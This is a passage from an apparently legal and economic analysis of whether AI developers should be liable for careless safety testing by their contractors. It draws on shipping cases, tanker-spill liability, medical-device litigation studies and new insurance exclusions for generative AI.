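The present law also affects whom companies hire. Arlen and MacLeod (2005) argue in *Beyond Master-Servant* that making organisations liable for employees but not for contractors encourages them to use contractors who cannot pay damages. A developer choosing between a careful in-house team and a cheap testing firm with little capital currently has a legal reason to prefer the firm, and the fitness duty would remove that reason.

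### When the duty would change little

If the testing firm has $100 million and is liable to the victims, careful testing already saves it $5 million. According to Sykes, it then matters little which company is liable, provided the two can cheaply divide the cost by contract. A liable developer can demand an indemnity from the testing firm, and a liable testing firm can raise its price.

But a wealthy firm has no such incentive if a court would hold that it owed strangers no duty of care, and an AI tester has no money to lose. In both situations, the developer's liability may be the only legal pressure to test carefully.

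The duty is also unlikely to improve testing when the developer has no practical way of finding the mistake. The loose nuts in *The Muncaster Castle* were a mistake of this kind, and Gard thought a careful shipowner could do "not very much" more. Such a developer might still limit what its agent can do or hire a better-insured firm, but if it does neither, the duty only changes who bears the loss.

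| Situation | What careful testing saves the tester | What it saves the developer under the duty | Likely effect on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm has $10 million | $0.5 million | $4.5 million to $5 million | Large, if the developer can check the work |
| The firm has $100 million and is liable to victims | $5 million | Little, if it can recover from the firm | Small |
| The firm has $100 million but owes victims no duty of care | Nothing | Up to $5 million | Large |
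| An AI system does the testing | Nothing | $5 million | Large, if the developer can check the work |
| The firm has $10 million and nobody could detect its mistake | $0.5 million | Nothing that it can act on | Small |

The duty could even make a contractor less careful. Sykes cites evidence that employers very rarely use their right to recover damages from the employees who caused the harm. If victims always sue the developer, and the developer never sues the testing firm, the firm no longer risks losing even the $500,000 that gave it a reason to be careful.

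Sykes raises this concern about *Maloney v. Rath*, the case of the badly repaired brakes. Car owners cannot easily judge a mechanic's work, and suing the mechanic afterwards is expensive, so making owners liable might weaken the mechanic's incentive to do good work. But if bad repairs come from inattention or incompetence, financial incentives would do little to prevent them. Sykes concludes that the rule's efficiency depends on "exceptionally difficult empirical questions".

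A developer is better placed than Ramona Rath to keep its contractor careful, because it hires testers repeatedly and employs people who understand the work. What works depends on the kind of mistake. Spot checks would discourage testers from saving effort by marking a test as passed without running it. But a tester who overlooks a changed default setting gains nothing by it, so a second reviewer is likely to help more than a threat to withhold the fee.

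### Harm greater than the developer's assets

The developer can be judgment proof too. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion of assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programmes, and without any of them the risk of that harm would be 2%.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Average harm to others | Average liability, if the developer is liable |
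|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic one, since moving up to the advanced programme costs $40 million and saves it only $25 million. A negligence rule works better if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer can then avoid the whole $50 million liability by spending the extra $40 million.

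Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes, depending on how closely courts' judgments follow the reductions in risk. His figures support this only for the advanced programme. The comprehensive programme costs $190 million more than the basic one but would save this developer at most $50 million under any liability rule. If courts insisted on the comprehensive programme, a developer that cared only about money would choose the basic one instead.

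The fitness duty could weaken the incentive further, because a developer that pays for the advanced programme may still be liable if a contractor does part of it badly. On these figures, the advanced programme is no longer worthwhile if the developer thinks there is more than a 40% chance that a contractor's hidden mistake would make it liable anyway. A developer that can supervise its contractors well should be able to keep that chance below 40%, but it would still have no financial reason to adopt the comprehensive programme. For harm on this scale, a regulator would have to require the precautions before release, as Ramakrishnan himself recommends.

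### Reasons not to look for danger

Ramakrishnan warns that liability can also discourage developers from investigating risks, because an investigation creates evidence that the developer knew about the danger. That evidence can lead to punitive damages as well as compensation. The investigation may also help victims prove the product caused their injuries. Manufacturers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can make them test their products and report dangers. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers have more reason to stay ignorant because they face no comparable regulation.

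A study of medical devices supports part of this argument. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept reports of problems with about 100 categories of device out of its public database. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that whether such reports were public significantly affected the likelihood of lawsuits. A company that expects public reports to lead to lawsuits has a financial reason to keep them private.

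The fitness duty would add to the temptation in one respect, because a developer that is legally responsible for its testing firm's work has to worry about the firm's emails and draft reports as well as its own.

The best reply is that a careful developer needs records to defend itself. Suppose a developer tests carelessly and a $100 million loss follows. The victims can prove carelessness 80% of the time if the test records are complete, but only 30% of the time if there are none. If the victims have the burden of proof, having no records saves the developer $50 million on average. If the developer has to prove that its work was careful, it will probably lose without records, as the owners of the *Fjord Wind* did because evidence was missing.

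A reversed burden of proof therefore encourages developers to run and record the tests that a court would expect. It gives them much less reason to look for dangers nobody else has thought of, because a court is unlikely to blame them for missing those. Developers are most tempted to stay ignorant of new risks, where society relies most on what they discover.

Liability can also affect how a developer releases a model. Ramakrishnan points out that a hosted model can leave logs linking it to a cyberattack, while victims may struggle to show that an attacker used a particular downloaded model. A developer could therefore reduce its legal risk by making its model downloadable, which is the more dangerous form of release. Strict liability does nothing to offset this incentive, but under negligence or the fitness duty, a court could hold that choosing this form of release was careless.

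### Would outside testers refuse the work?

A testing firm may turn down work when the fee is small and the potential claim is large. Similar decisions have had very bad results in the medical implant industry.

In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products caused widespread problems. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. These suppliers earned only a small part of their revenue from implant makers, and many stopped selling to them.

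Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared American patents for implants with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants to see how material suppliers' fear of lawsuits affected products that had not failed. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Patents by American firms also fell relative to those by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This makes it less likely that implant patents fell because patients had lost interest in implants.

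In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer failures. They say the same thing could happen in AI, because large suppliers serve many small companies that may go bankrupt.

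The implant suppliers risked liability because the manufacturer could not pay. Under the fitness duty, by contrast, a victim can recover everything from a solvent developer, and a contract can cap what the developer then recovers from its tester. Testers would face more risk with a small, uninsured developer, and might reasonably refuse to work for one or ask it to show that it could pay a claim.

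Some developers may move testing in-house because employees are easier to control than an independent firm that may publish its findings. The duty gives them no direct legal advantage for this, since they are liable for careless testing whether employees or an outside firm does it. Because outside testers have caught problems that developers missed, courts could counter the incentive by treating a thorough independent test as better evidence of care than an internal one.

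Courts should also avoid penalising extra tests. Suppose a developer's own testing already meets the standard of reasonable care, and it pays a contractor for an extra test, which the contractor does badly. If nobody skipped other checks because of the extra test, strangers are no worse off than they would be without it. Holding the developer liable would discourage others from ordering extra tests, so the court should ask whether the work as a whole was careful enough.

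### What oil companies did after the *Exxon Valdez*

The tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, belonged to a major oil company that could pay. New federal and state laws then greatly increased liability for spills, and many states set no limit. Observers predicted that the big companies would leave American waters to small operators with old ships and little money.

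*Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) found that the major oil companies instead carried more crude oil in American waters than before, both in total and as a share of the trade.

Brooks explains the result with a simple model. A company can do a risky job itself or hire a contractor that can pay for only half the damage from an accident. If the company never has to pay the other half, hiring the contractor is cheaper, even though the contractor takes less care. Once the chance that the company will have to pay that half exceeds 70%, it is better off doing the job itself. When Brooks doubles the damage, this threshold falls to about 57%. The fitness duty would raise that chance to nearly 100% for a solvent developer whose contractor was careless.

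Companies in other industries have reacted differently. Brooks cites a study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins that attributes a rise of roughly 20% in the number of small American corporations to attempts to escape liability for long-term hazards. He also mentions petrochemical companies that hired contractors to train and supervise some workers, although the companies could often have done it better themselves. In the model, a large company's reaction depends on whether it expects to pay anyway, so these examples fit the argument for a non-delegable duty better than they first appear to.

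The tanker study shows who carried the oil, not how much they spent on safety. A fall in spills after 1990 would not settle the question either, because the federal Oil Pollution Act of 1990 also required double hulls. Brown and Savage (1996), in *The Economics Of Double-Hulled Tankers*, estimated that the benefits of that requirement were probably only about 20% of its costs. Higher spending does not prove that a rule works, because the precautions may be worth less than they cost.

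The same difficulty arises with the carrier's duty of seaworthiness. Ships have to pass regular inspections by classification societies such as Lloyd's Register, regardless of who pays for damaged cargo. If casualties fall, the cause may be better inspection, better engines or better charts. A convincing study would need ships that faced the same inspections under different liability rules, but most trading nations have adopted much the same rules. Inspection can also create risks, as it did when the *Muncaster Castle*'s valve covers had to come off for a survey.

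### Do lawsuits make products safer?

Galasso and Luo's medical device study offers more direct evidence on this question. They followed 45 leading manufacturers from 1995 to 2020 and measured new products by applications to the FDA. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits, about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to introduce a device in the same category. Other companies selling that kind of device also cut back, though by less.

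The slowdown did not spread to other kinds of device, and it ended soon after the lawsuits did. Companies kept filing patents at the usual rate. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries and by how often the companies' patents dealt with safety.

In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law generally blocks state-law claims over medical devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices fell while the review remained in place, which let Galasso and Luo separate the effect of liability from that of regulation. They confirmed that litigation itself reduced new product introductions.

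Earlier research suggests the same. Galasso and Luo report that Viscusi and Moore found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s tended to spend more on research and development. Galasso and Luo themselves later found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability. These companies may have been developing safer products because liability made safety more valuable.

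None of these studies measured how much companies spent on testing, and most of the lawsuits concerned the manufacturers' own products rather than a contractor's mistake. Still, the studies suggest that liability could plausibly lead AI developers to build safer agents and delay some releases. They also suggest that liability does the most damage when it falls on a supplier with little to gain from the product, which is a reason to make the developer pay first.

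### Why shipowners insure one another

Most foreign owners of tankers that call at American ports insure their liabilities through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, according to Jin (1999). The clubs are mutual insurers, so the shipowners they insure share one another's losses. A careful owner therefore has a reason to want the club to exclude badly run ships or charge them more.

Insurance can support or weaken the incentive to take care. In Shavell's model, it supports the incentive if the insurer can observe how careful a customer is and set the premium accordingly. In the testing example, an insurer that could observe the testing might charge a developer that tested carelessly $5 million and a careful one almost nothing, so careful testing would save the developer as much as it would without insurance. If the insurer charged both the same, the developer would gain nothing by paying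 for better tests.

An insurer can check a ship fairly easily, because surveyors can inspect it and its accident record usually covers many years. But even a good survey might not reveal how tightly a repairer fastened a nut. Clubs can also teach their members what courts expect. Gard and the UK P&I Club both published accounts of the *Fjord Wind* decision, and any shipowner could learn from them to get evidence from its engine builder.

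The fitness duty would give careful developers more reason to buy insurance. Shavell's model predicts that companies will not insure against negligence claims if they can avoid those claims by taking proper care. Under the duty, a developer could not always avoid claims this way.

A mutual insurer for frontier developers would face problems that the shipping clubs largely avoid. Only a few such developers exist, and they are competitors who may not want to show one another their test results. One faulty agent could also bring thousands of claims at once. A mutual might work better for the many small companies that build agents, provided they do not all rely on the same model.

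### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Until recently, many liability policies did not mention AI, so they might have covered harm it caused. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that the exclusions are optional for insurers, and that other policies, such as those for cyber risks or technology companies' professional mistakes, may still cover some AI losses.

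One of the new forms removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms arising from generative AI. Another removes cover for injury and damage from a company's products and completed work, which would include many claims against a developer. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the exclusion applies to both the use and the development of AI. If a testing firm's professional insurance had that exclusion, it might not cover the firm's main business.

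In July 2026 nobody knew how many insurers would adopt the ISO forms. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted in Carrier Management, expected some version of an AI exclusion to spread rapidly but thought some insurers would charge extra for the risk instead. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are adding exclusions more often than explicit AI cover.

These exclusions make the example of the firm with $10 million more realistic. A firm whose insurer would have paid a $100 million claim may now have only its own assets, so it has less reason to be careful and victims are less likely to recover damages from it. Both effects strengthen the case for making a solvent developer answer for the firm's work. A small developer may also lose its insurance, in which case the duty would do little for either safety or compensation.

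A legislature could require developers to carry insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that such a requirement tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. The requirement may also keep companies with few assets out of useful activities. Insurers of AI developers could ask for complete test logs and rerun a sample of the tests before setting a premium. Until insurers can do this reliably, making developers bear the first part of each loss would be safer, because careless testing would still cost them money.
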